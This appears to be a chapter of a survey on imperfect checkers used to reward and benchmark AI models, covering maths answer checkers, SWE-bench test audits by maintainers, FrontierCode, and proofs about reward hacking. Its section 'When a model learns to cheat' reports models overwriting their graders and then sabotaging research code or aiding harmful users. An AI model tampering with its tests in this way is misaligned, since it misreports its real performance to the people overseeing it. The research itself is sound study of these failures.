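Xin's method can be used to test a checker before training, without human grading. A designer takes answers known to be correct, rewrites some without changing their meaning, and changes others to make them wrong. The checker makes an error whenever it rejects an answer of the first kind or accepts one of the second. The test runs on ordinary processors. It also distinguishes a checker that rejects an answer from one that crashes on it, because the two problems need different repairs.

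*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) compares a loose checker with a strict one and examines the answers on which they disagree. One deliberately faulty checker accepted any response in which the right number came first, so it passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, and matching numbers more tightly reduced it to zero. On a separate set of 100 responses, Math-Verify accepted all ten that mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker rejected those ten and still accepted all 40 right answers. But it failed to parse 24 of the responses, compared with 10 for Math-Verify, so it might well reject more right answers on a wider range of notation.

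Such tests can predict some of the damage. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their access-rule checkers and did a short trial run to see how often every attempt got the same reward. Together, the tests and the trial run predicted which kind of failure each checker would cause. Nobody has shown that this works equally well for mathematics.

A test before training also covers only the errors that someone thought to include, and the policy may later write answers unlike any in the test. *Checking the Checkers* cites a model judge, working without reference answers, that caught 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The survey therefore recommends measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. This requires an audit, and rare false acceptances are hard to find that way, as a later section explains. When the checker runs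 a program's tests instead of comparing answers, even the designers may not know every requirement a correct solution must meet.

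## Software repairs scored by tests and judged by maintainers

There are many right ways to repair a program, so checkers for code usually run the program instead of comparing it with an answer key. A *test* runs part of the program on a chosen input and checks the result. A program that passes works on that input but may still fail on others, and nobody may want to maintain the new code. Open-source projects have *maintainers*, who read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it (add it to the project). Their judgement can be used to audit the tests, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published such an audit in March 2026.

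### From a bug report to a yes or no

METR studied SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from twelve projects written in the Python language. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain where the problems came from. Somebody reported a bug, a programmer wrote a fix along with new or altered tests, and the maintainers merged it. The benchmark gives a model the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. The model writes its own change without seeing the tests, and the checker then runs two groups of them:

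1. tests that failed because of the bug and passed after the human fix
2. tests that passed before the fix and should still pass

The attempt succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups.

In one problem, a function solves equations such as x⁵ = 289 in arithmetic modulo 17, where only the remainder after division by 17 matters. Since 289 is 17 × 17, its remainder is 0, so x = 0 is a solution, but the function failed to return it. A test could check that the function's solutions to this equation include 0. A repair that handled only the number 289 would pass that test but wouldn't help anyone with a different equation.

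Tests also don't measure whether code is readable or duplicates something the project already has. The checker runs only the project's tests in files that the programmer changed or added. Brand and Denain cite research in which some AI-written changes passed these tests but broke others in the project.

An experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the problems in under an hour, and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django.

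### What the maintainers accepted

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change. It asked them to review each one as they normally would and either accept it or request revisions. It also told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models because maintainers normally expect a fix to include tests.

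For comparison, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human changes about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the disagreements were probably over finishing touches.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted rate would be

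34 / 0.68 = 50%.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good changes and never accept a bad one. The share they accept is then 0.68 times the share that is good, so dividing by 0.68 recovers the good share. The test scores need no adjustment because the human-written changes all pass.

On average, the models' success rate was 24.2 percentage points higher according to the tests than according to the maintainers, or 34.9 points higher without the adjustment. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR counted attempts that failed the tests as rejections. It concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed.

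The adjustment rests on only 47 changes. A 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large. But METR found a similar gap, 23.8 points before any adjustment, with a more forgiving measure that counted a change as a success if the maintainer put it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Around 85% of the human changes met that standard.

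The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some didn't properly fix the bug, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. In the first two cases, the tests missed the kind of fault they exist to catch. In the third, the tests worked as designed, but the criterion left out something maintainers care about.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where it had passed without properly fixing the bug. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in code quality.

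The tests rarely rejected changes that the maintainers considered valid. The 31 changes that failed the tests covered 27 problems, and the maintainers considered a failed change valid on only one of these problems (3.7%). With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually revise after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions might well resolve many of the complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may do better. METR also found that the success rate judged by maintainers was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the rate judged by tests, but it regards this as only suggestive. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points,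 with a standard error of 12.1.

A maintainer's acceptance is also a proxy. Someone who only wants the bug fixed may be happy with clumsy code that works, but the maintainer has to work with that code for years.

### Passing by remembering

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove flawed problems from an older set, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and serious faults were found in 59.4% of them.

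Most of the faults would make a good repair fail. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the problem description. The missing solution to x⁵ = 289 is one of these. The human programmer had fixed three bugs in that function at once, and the tests covered all three, but the models were given a description of only one. They often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

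OpenAI audited only problems that its model found difficult, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, the overall rate would be 16%. Brand and Denain had estimated 5–10% in 2025. METR found one false rejection in 27 problems, but it counted only correct repairs that models had written and the tests had rejected. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which checked whether the tests could reject any correct repair. An unfair test doesn't always cause a false rejection, because the model's repair may also be bad.

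Unfair tests become more misleading when a model has seen the answers, because a model that remembers what the human programmer wrote can pass tests that a better programmer would fail. Models may have seen the answers because the projects are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their human fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the problem description never clearly asked for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release notes.

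OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken. Some tests were too strict, but human reviewers also found tests that accepted incomplete fixes, and chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones could score at most 70%, so at least about 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken problems.

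### Grading whether a maintainer would merge

In June 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark that aims to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the developers listed what they would look for in a review and marked some criteria as *blockers*, meaning they would not merge a change that failed any of them.

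A change that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. For example, if the criteria have a total weight of 10, a change that meets every blocker but misses minor criteria with a combined weight of 2 scores 0.8. As with the revised reward for the terminal agent, a failed change cannot score higher than a successful one.

Ordinary tests check whether the change works. Other checks cover things that SWE-bench Verified ignores:

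- The agent has to write tests of its own, and these must fail on the original code. If they pass there, they don't detect the bug.
- A program checks that the agent has changed only the files it needed to, and not too many lines.
- A language model reviews the code against the maintainer's written standards.
- On complex tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the agent's choice of names, so that a working repair doesn't fail over a name like "get_annotation".

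Each task's author also tries to get a lazy or wrong solution past the criteria, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If the valid solution fails, the criteria are too rigid. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro, though they describe the figure as false acceptances in one place and as both false acceptances and false rejections in another.

The second version came out in October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers, with more emphasis on requirements that the agent has to work out for itself. If the same bug exists in two places and the request mentions only one, for example, the agent should find and fix both. These are some of the scores at launch, with those on the previous version:

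| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November. These scores are averages that include partial credit, so they aren't the share of changes a maintainer would merge. That share should be at least as high as the score, because a change that clears every blocker can score less than 1.

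The maintainers wrote the criteria, but programs and a language model apply them. Lu and colleagues don't report a blind comparison like METR's, in which maintainers judge the same changes afresh, so nobody outside Cognition can tell how closely the scores follow real decisions. Maintainers' past decisions are also an imperfect standard. In 80% of the tasks in the second version, Cognition uses a reference solution that differs from the code the project merged, partly because its audits kept finding faults in the merged code, including a security hole.

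### Training on leaky tests

Tests are also the usual reward when developers train models to write code, and many tests let wrong programs through. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which an automated attacker tried to get repairs known to be wrong past the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 28.5% of the problems it tried. That rate measures what a deliberate attack can find, and a model in training may never come across the same gaps in the tests.

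Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what happens when a model trains on tests like these. The tasks were 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, which has about three tests per exercise. Another project has written about 105 extra tests for each. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same exercises for 400 steps, rewarding some for passing the original tests and others for passing the extra ones. Zhang repeated this five times and scored every copy with the extra tests on 292 new exercises.

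The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the others, but scored 0.20 points lower on the new exercises. That difference is well within the range of chance, and the results make a loss of more than about 0.75 points unlikely. Both groups scored slightly higher than the untrained model. The leaky original tests therefore made training look more successful than it was, but did not detectably harm what the models learned.

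Zhang's explanation is that the model wasn't learning to exploit gaps in the tests. Wrong programs made up about the same share of rewarded attempts at the end of training as at the beginning, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. When a right program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. The share of wrong programs held steady even though, in about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests.

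This result is reassuring, but only for small models, short exercises and short training runs. Zhang also found signs that models trained on the original tests improved about 1.6 points less on new exercises whose original tests were leaky. This difference came from a later look at the data, depended heavily on a few exercises, and didn't clearly recur with two other models.

The gaps in the tests were easy to find before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted well which exercises would later reward false acceptances (a rank correlation of 0.80). On the exercises it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the rest. According to *Checking the Checkers*, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false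 acceptances.

### When a model learns to cheat

Outcomes are much worse when a model can interfere with the checker. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Wu and Tang in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. The model's early attempts to cheat failed, and it went back to honest work before trying again successfully. By the end of training, it cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Models cheated most readily when honest work earned little reward.

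Wu and Tang then looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and gave less credit to attempts that showed it strongly. The share of problems solved rose to 12.0%. Cheating fell substantially, but the model still cheated in 24.9% of its attempts.

Models can also pick up cheating from examples. In another experiment in the survey, Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on a task where the policy could overwrite the tests, and two learned to do so. They also trained six models that had first imitated recorded solutions, only 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of these began cheating within 100 steps of reward training, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all, so access to the tests doesn't always lead to cheating.

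Zhang cites a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that a model that learns to cheat can go on to misbehave much more widely. The team gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by cooperating with users who had harmful aims and by trying to sabotage research code.

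Preventing the cheating stopped the wider misbehaviour, and more varied safety training also helped. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, perhaps because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being malicious. The team had supplied the information and chosen vulnerable tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

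Zhang's wrong programs contained mistakes that the tests missed, and none looked like an attempt to cheat. This matters when choosing a remedy, because extra tests catch mistakes but don't stop a model that can rewrite the tests.

### Stricter tests or human review

Blocking the policy's access to the checker is the easiest improvement to justify, because it needn't reject any good repairs. *Checking the Checkers* reports that tighter security around one set of graders cut cheating by agents from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without changing their success at the tasks.

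Adding tests involves more of a trade-off, because the new tests can reject correct programs. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only about 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as inputs that the exercise did not require programs to handle. Tests written by language models can be worse. In the audit that used an automated attacker, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to close the gaps rejected the known correct repair. A designer can catch the worst of these by running each new test on the human fix, and preferably on a second valid solution written differently.

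Whether a strict test is worth its false rejections depends on whether it is used for training or benchmarking. In training, it is usually safer for the test to be too strict, because random false rejections mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that the policy can trigger can ruin it. In a benchmark, a strict test can give a capable model a low score and favour one that has memorised the original fix.

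Human review catches faults that no test covers, but it is slow and inconsistent. Even Zhang's short training runs needed at least 3,200 verdicts each, more than ten times as many as METR's four maintainers gave on AI-written changes. METR's figures allow a rough comparison of tests and maintainers using J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. If 33% of attempts were good, the tests accepted about 24 of every 67 bad ones, or 36%. If the tests also rejected no good ones, their J is 0.64. A maintainer who never accepts a bad change but rejects 32% of good ones has a J of 0.68, only slightly better.

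That comparison leaves out an important difference in how tests and maintainers make mistakes. A gap in a set of tests is the same on every attempt, so a policy has many chances to find it. Two maintainers may disagree about the same change, so a second opinion can correct some of the first one's mistakes. But a policy trained on maintainers' approval could learn to write code that looks good to them, much as chatbots learned to please their users. FrontierCode takes less of maintainers' time by having them write the criteria once and using programs to apply them to every attempt.

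This makes the maintainers' preferences part of the definition of success, even those that don't affect how the program runs. One FrontierCode task requires a new function to print every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this prints the same text in the same place, but it fails a blocker and scores 0. They object that if somebody later changed where the new function sends its output, only the first line of these warnings would move, which is a good reason for the maintainer to insist on using the function throughout.

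## What can be proved about optimising a yes/no measure

A proof can cover every policy at once, including policies that nobody has trained yet, but only while its assumptions hold. The simplest result needs no assumption about how the policy learns. Every attempt that meets the goal either passes the check or is a false rejection, and every attempt that passes either meets the goal or is a false acceptance. With each quantity as a share of all attempts, it follows that

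true success rate = pass rate − false acceptances + false rejections.

Suppose training changes the figures like this:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50% | 80% |
| False acceptances | 5% | 35% |
| False rejections | 5% | 2% |
| True success rate | 50% | 47% |

The pass rate rises by 30 points and true success falls by 3. Both before and after training, 45% of attempts pass and meet the goal, so the entire rise in passes comes from false acceptances. The 3-point fall comes from a loss of good attempts that the checker rejected. Those attempts earned no reward, so training did nothing to preserve them.

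An audit has to sample rejections as well as passes to estimate the two error terms. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit of programs that check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. A mathematically trained author judged 101 accepted answers and 76 rejected ones, and disagreed with the checker on two of each. If the checker accepted 60% of all attempts, false acceptances would be 0.60 × 2/101 = 1.2% of the total and false rejections 0.40 × 2/76 = 1.1%, so the true success rate would be 59.9%. With samples this small, as many as 7% of the accepted answers could be wrong.

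### Floors and ceilings

A criterion is *sufficient* for the goal if every attempt that passes meets the goal. It then produces no false acceptances, so the true success rate equals the pass rate plus the rate of false rejections, which makes it at least as high as the pass rate. A criterion is *necessary* if every attempt that meets the goal passes. It then produces no false rejections, so the true success rate is at most the pass rate.

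NJFun's exact-match criterion gave a lower bound on the true success rate, because queries that matched exactly found the right entries and those that didn't could still find suitable ones. For software repair, the test pass rate is closer to an upper bound, because good repairs seldom fail the tests but many bad ones pass.

Under a sufficient criterion, the pass rate is a lower bound on the true success rate, so it can rise while true success falls. Suppose the criterion passes 50% of attempts and wrongly rejects another 30%, so true success is 80%. If training raises the pass rate to 60% but cuts false rejections to 5%, true success drops to 65%. The new pass rate proves an improvement only if it is higher than the old true success rate. Under a necessary criterion, a rise in the pass rate never proves an improvement, but a pass rate below the old true success rate proves a decline.

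A designer who has both a sufficient criterion and a necessary one can put lower and upper bounds on the true success rate. If 55% of appointment bookings meet a strict list of conditions that guarantees a satisfied caller, and 80% meet a relaxed list that every satisfied caller's booking must meet, then between 55% and 80% of callers are satisfied.

The bracket may be too wide to be useful. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checkers whose rejections are reliable but whose passes are not. Public tests for code rejected 82–91% of wrong programs, while a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems rejected only 9–13% of wrong ones. Suppose 40% of attempts are right and the checker never rejects a right one. If it rejects 85% of the wrong attempts, the pass rate is 49%, which is a fairly informative ceiling on the share that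 are right. If it rejects only 10% of them, the pass rate is 94%.

Each bound also requires the implication to hold for every behaviour the policy can reach, including behaviour that appears only during training. Passing a set of tests may guarantee a working program until the policy learns to overwrite the tests. A mathematics checker that parses only fractions may accept every right answer until the model starts writing decimals. Sampling the untrained policy's attempts can't rule out such changes. Ruling them out requires an argument about the checker that holds under any policy, like the one for NJFun's exact matches.

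### Imitating successful attempts

Developers often improve a model by collecting its attempts, keeping the ones that passed and training the model to imitate them. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this cannot lower the measured success rate if the imitation is exact.

The proof is short for a single decision. Write π(a) for how often the old policy picks option a, Q(a) for the chance of success after picking it, and V for the overall success rate. Among the successful attempts, option a appears with frequency π(a)·Q(a)/V, and the new policy picks it with that probability. The new success rate is therefore

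Σ π(a)·Q(a)² / V = V + (variance of Q) / V.

A variance is never negative, so the rate can't fall. The gain as a proportion of V is the variance of Q divided by V². Russo calls this *action-influence*. It is large when success depends heavily on which option the policy picks.

The gain from imitating successful attempts can be tiny. In Russo's example, a policy chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Half its attempts succeed, and 50.5% of those successes came from the better option. A policy that imitates the successes therefore picks the better option 50.5% of the time and succeeds in 50.005% of attempts. Always picking the better option would give 50.5%, so imitation closes only 1% of the gap. If the options succeeded 10% and 90% of the time, one round of imitation would raise the success rate from 50% to 82%.

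Russo proves that, for a series of decisions, the relative increase in the chance of success from any point onwards is at least as large as the action-influence at that point. The result also bears on ordinary training with a 0-or-1 reward. If the developer collects fresh attempts after every small update, imitating the successes moves the policy in the same direction as following the slope of the success rate.

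In practice, imitation is never exact. For a model that writes text, Russo bounds the resulting error in the success rate by √(Δ/2), where Δ is how far the model's imitation loss is above the lowest possible value. A Δ of 0.02 could therefore lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points, far more than the gain in the example with two nearly equal options.

### Imitating what a proxy accepts

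Russo's guarantee is about whatever criterion picks out the successes. If that criterion is a proxy, the pass rate still can't fall, but true success can. Russo compares a proxy with a *faithful* criterion, one that measures the goal itself. For one decision, with the policy otherwise unchanged,

(goal gain using the proxy) / (goal gain using the faithful criterion) = √(proxy's action-influence / faithful criterion's action-influence) × correlation of advantages.

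An option's advantage is its chance of success minus the average over the options. The correlation is high if the options that make a pass more likely also make meeting the goal more likely. The square root measures how sharply the proxy separates the options, compared with the faithful criterion. Because the square root is never negative, the sign of the correlation determines whether the proxy helps or harms.

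Take an invented policy that picks each of three options a third of the time and meets the goal in half its attempts:

| Option | Goal met | New share, faithful criterion | Proxy passes | New share, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| B | 50% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 40% | 27% | 0% | 0% |

Imitating the attempts that met the goal raises true success from 50% to 51.3%. Imitating the attempts that passed the proxy raises it to 60%, because the proxy accepts only option A. This second gain is 7.5 times the first, which is the product of the square root (8.7) and the correlation (0.87). If the proxy had accepted only option C, the correlation would have been −0.87 and true success would have dropped to 40%.

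A similar calculation shows how a criterion can be too strict. Russo imagines 100 options that each earn a score between 0 and 1. One averages 0.9 and is fairly consistent, while the other 99 average 0.5 and mostly score near 0 or near 1. With a pass mark of 0.8, the good option passes about 92% of the time and a typical other option about 30%. With a pass mark of 0.99, the good option passes only about 1.5% of the time and a typical other option about 6%, so imitating the passes moves the policy away from the best option. In this example, moderately high pass marks beat the faithful criterion, but very high ones made the policy worse than before.

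### How reward can rise while correctness falls

If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, exact imitation also leaves the mixture of passes unchanged. The invented checker from the opening section accepted 75 attempts in 100, of which 60 met the goal, and rejected 25, of which 5 met it. If those attempts were all answers to one question, a policy that exactly imitated the passes would have every attempt accepted, and 80% would meet the goal, up from 65%. False acceptances would also rise, from 15 in 100 attempts to 20.

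Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) call this filtering in *Wrong the Same Way*. They restate a known result that the best policy under a 0-or-1 reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, is also a filter. It makes passes more common but leaves the ratio of wrong passes to right ones unchanged on each question. True success can collapse only if training changes that ratio.

Moya and colleagues work out when this happens, assuming that the checker never rejects a right answer. Write p for the pass rate and q for the share of passes that are wrong. True success is then p(1 − q), and over a short stretch of training it changes by about

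(1 − q) × (rise in p) − p × (rise in q).

Reward rises while correctness falls if and only if the second term is larger than the first at some moment. Suppose p is 60% and q is 20%. If p rises by 1 point and q by 2, true success gains 0.8 points from the first term and loses 1.2 from the second, so it falls by about 0.4 points.

One cause is that small training steps favour answers that are already common. Suppose a question has one right answer, one wrong answer that passes and one wrong answer that fails. A small training step raises the model's stored tendency towards each passing answer in proportion to how often the model already gives that answer. If the wrong answer that passes is more common than the right one, its tendency rises more and its share grows. A model can also learn a feature that right answers share with wrong answers that pass, such as a format, and this may help the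 wrong ones more.

In small artificial problems, how correctness changed depended on the share of passes that were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, reward and correctness both improved. When 30% were wrong, correctness improved and then declined, and when 50% were wrong, it declined throughout.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each question included a hint in which those two digits were right and the rest were wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

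### The same mistake on many questions

The mixture can also shift because one model answers all the questions, so an update from one question affects the others. Li and colleagues studied this with 64 multiplication problems and a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the right product and one chosen wrong answer. The number of checker errors therefore stayed the same as the team varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

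Before training, about 13% of passes were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%, because the model was penalised for giving that answer on the other 63 problems. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, an average of 16% of passes were wrong at the end, and accuracy was 84% rather than 97%. The ten runs with the shared answer varied widely, with the share of wrong passes falling in five and rising to 56% in one. When every problem had its own copy of the model, the result no longer depended on whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

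Two fixes to a checker can be equal in size but differ greatly in value. Li and colleagues compared removing one widely shared error with removing the same number of scattered ones. Removing the shared error left the model 8 points more accurate at one training speed and 38 points more accurate at a faster one. The pass rate was at least 97.3% in every case, so it did not reveal the difference.

The model had about 100,000 parameters, and the team had planted the wrong answers in its earlier training. Whether large language models behave the same way is an open question, but it would fit some of the earlier results if they did. The gaps in Zhang's programming tests were mostly specific to one exercise and did not spread, while overwriting the tests works on every exercise.

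### Proxies that no policy can exploit

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy is safe however hard the policy optimises it. As defined in the opening section, a proxy is *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when their true rewards differ, but the true reward never falls when the proxy rises.

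The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic gives a higher score to a robot that cleans just the attic than to one that cleans the other two rooms. The owner prefers the second robot, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The robot can raise its proxy score only by cleaning more of the counted rooms, which gains the owner at least 1 point, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1, so the owner's total cannot fall.

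Even this proxy can rank robots wrongly when chance affects which rooms they clean. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, and another cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen always. The first scores higher on the proxy, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, by 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Among all policies that can act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is indifferent between all policies. A blog post by one of the team, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives a simple version of the proof, for policies that can flip a coin at the start and stick to the result:

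1. If the proxy is unhackable, some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both.
2. Mix these two by following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy earns the same true reward as one such mixture, with λ = α, and the same proxy reward as another, with λ = β.
3. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one measure and loses to it on the other. The proxy would then be hackable, so α and β must be equal for every policy, and the two measures rank all policies identically.

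Some imperfect checkers satisfy this condition. Suppose a checker's errors are random and depend only on whether an attempt is right. If the factor J from the section on mathematics is positive, the pass rate then increases linearly with true success, so the ranking is unchanged. Errors that depend on anything the policy can vary, such as wording, generally change the ranking.

Restricting the policy to near-optimal or nearly predictable behaviour doesn't avoid the theorem. With a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, but the blog post notes that this proxy can be almost a copy of the true reward, so the result is unlikely to help in practice. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, because training may never move between the bad pair of policies that makes it hackable. Their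 definition also includes cases where a policy with a low proxy reward does very well on the true reward, which is not a serious danger.

### Limiting how far training goes

Almost every proxy is hackable in principle, but a designer can limit the training. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward rises fastest in one fixed direction. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90° apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction improves both. Once the policy reaches a face, further training moves it along that face, which can lower the true reward while the proxy still rises.

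Suppose the designer knows that the two directions are at most θ apart. A step at an angle φ from the proxy's direction could be as much as φ + θ from the true one, and it may do harm once that sum exceeds 90°. Training should therefore stop when

proxy gain per unit of change in the policy < sin θ × the largest possible gain per unit.

For θ = 30°, that means stopping when the gain per unit of change is less than half the maximum possible. For θ = 60°, the cut-off is 87%.

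In 30,400 tests on small artificial environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ. If the designer's estimate of θ is too low, the rule may offer no protection.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar but more general result. Under its assumptions, even when a designer can convey only limited information about the goal, some proxy improves on the present if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, but a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy with so little information causes a catastrophe.

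Another approach limits how far the policy moves from a known starting point. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r, greater than zero, under a base policy such as ordinary human driving. They prove that for any new policy

(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ′ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)],

where σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy. The term χ² measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the base policy's. For each kind of behaviour, take the proportional change in how often it occurs and square it, then average the squares using the old frequencies.

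The same rise in a pass rate can be safe or harmful, depending on how much else training changes. The checker from the opening section has r = 0.54, and its pass rate rises from 75% to 90%. If training only filters, χ² is 0.12 and the formula guarantees that true success rises by at least 4.9 points. The actual rise is 9 points, from 65% to 74%. In the opening section's bad case, where only 50 of the 90 accepted attempts met the goal, χ² is 0.52 and the formula allows a fall of up to 23 points. The actual fall was 13 points.

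Laidlaw and colleagues turned the formula into a penalty and tested it in simulations. In one, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic, and average speed is the proxy for short journeys. A policy trained on speed alone blocked the slip roads, which kept the motorway fast but left the other cars waiting indefinitely. Its true reward was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for human-like driving and −1,150 with the penalty. The −1,150 is for the best of several penalty strengths, and choosing the best requires some measure of the true goal.

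### Limits of the training record

The stopping rule needs θ and the penalty needs r. Another result from Moya and colleagues implies that neither can be obtained from the training data alone. Their result covers a monitoring program that has access to everything training produces, including every question, answer, verdict and internal number of the model, but has no information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts.

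Now imagine two worlds with the same checker, where every answer it accepts is right in the first world but some are wrong in the second. The checker gives each answer the same verdict in both worlds, so with the same random choices the model gives the same answers, receives the same rewards and makes the same updates. Any alarm based on the training record that goes off in the second world therefore also goes off in the first, where it is a false alarm.

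Knowing that false acceptances exist isn't enough to reliably identify or remove them. For any accepted answer, there is a world consistent with the record in which the monitor has at least a 50% chance of labelling it wrongly. No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer false acceptances without losing right answers, because in some other world consistent with the record, the right answers and the false acceptances are swapped.

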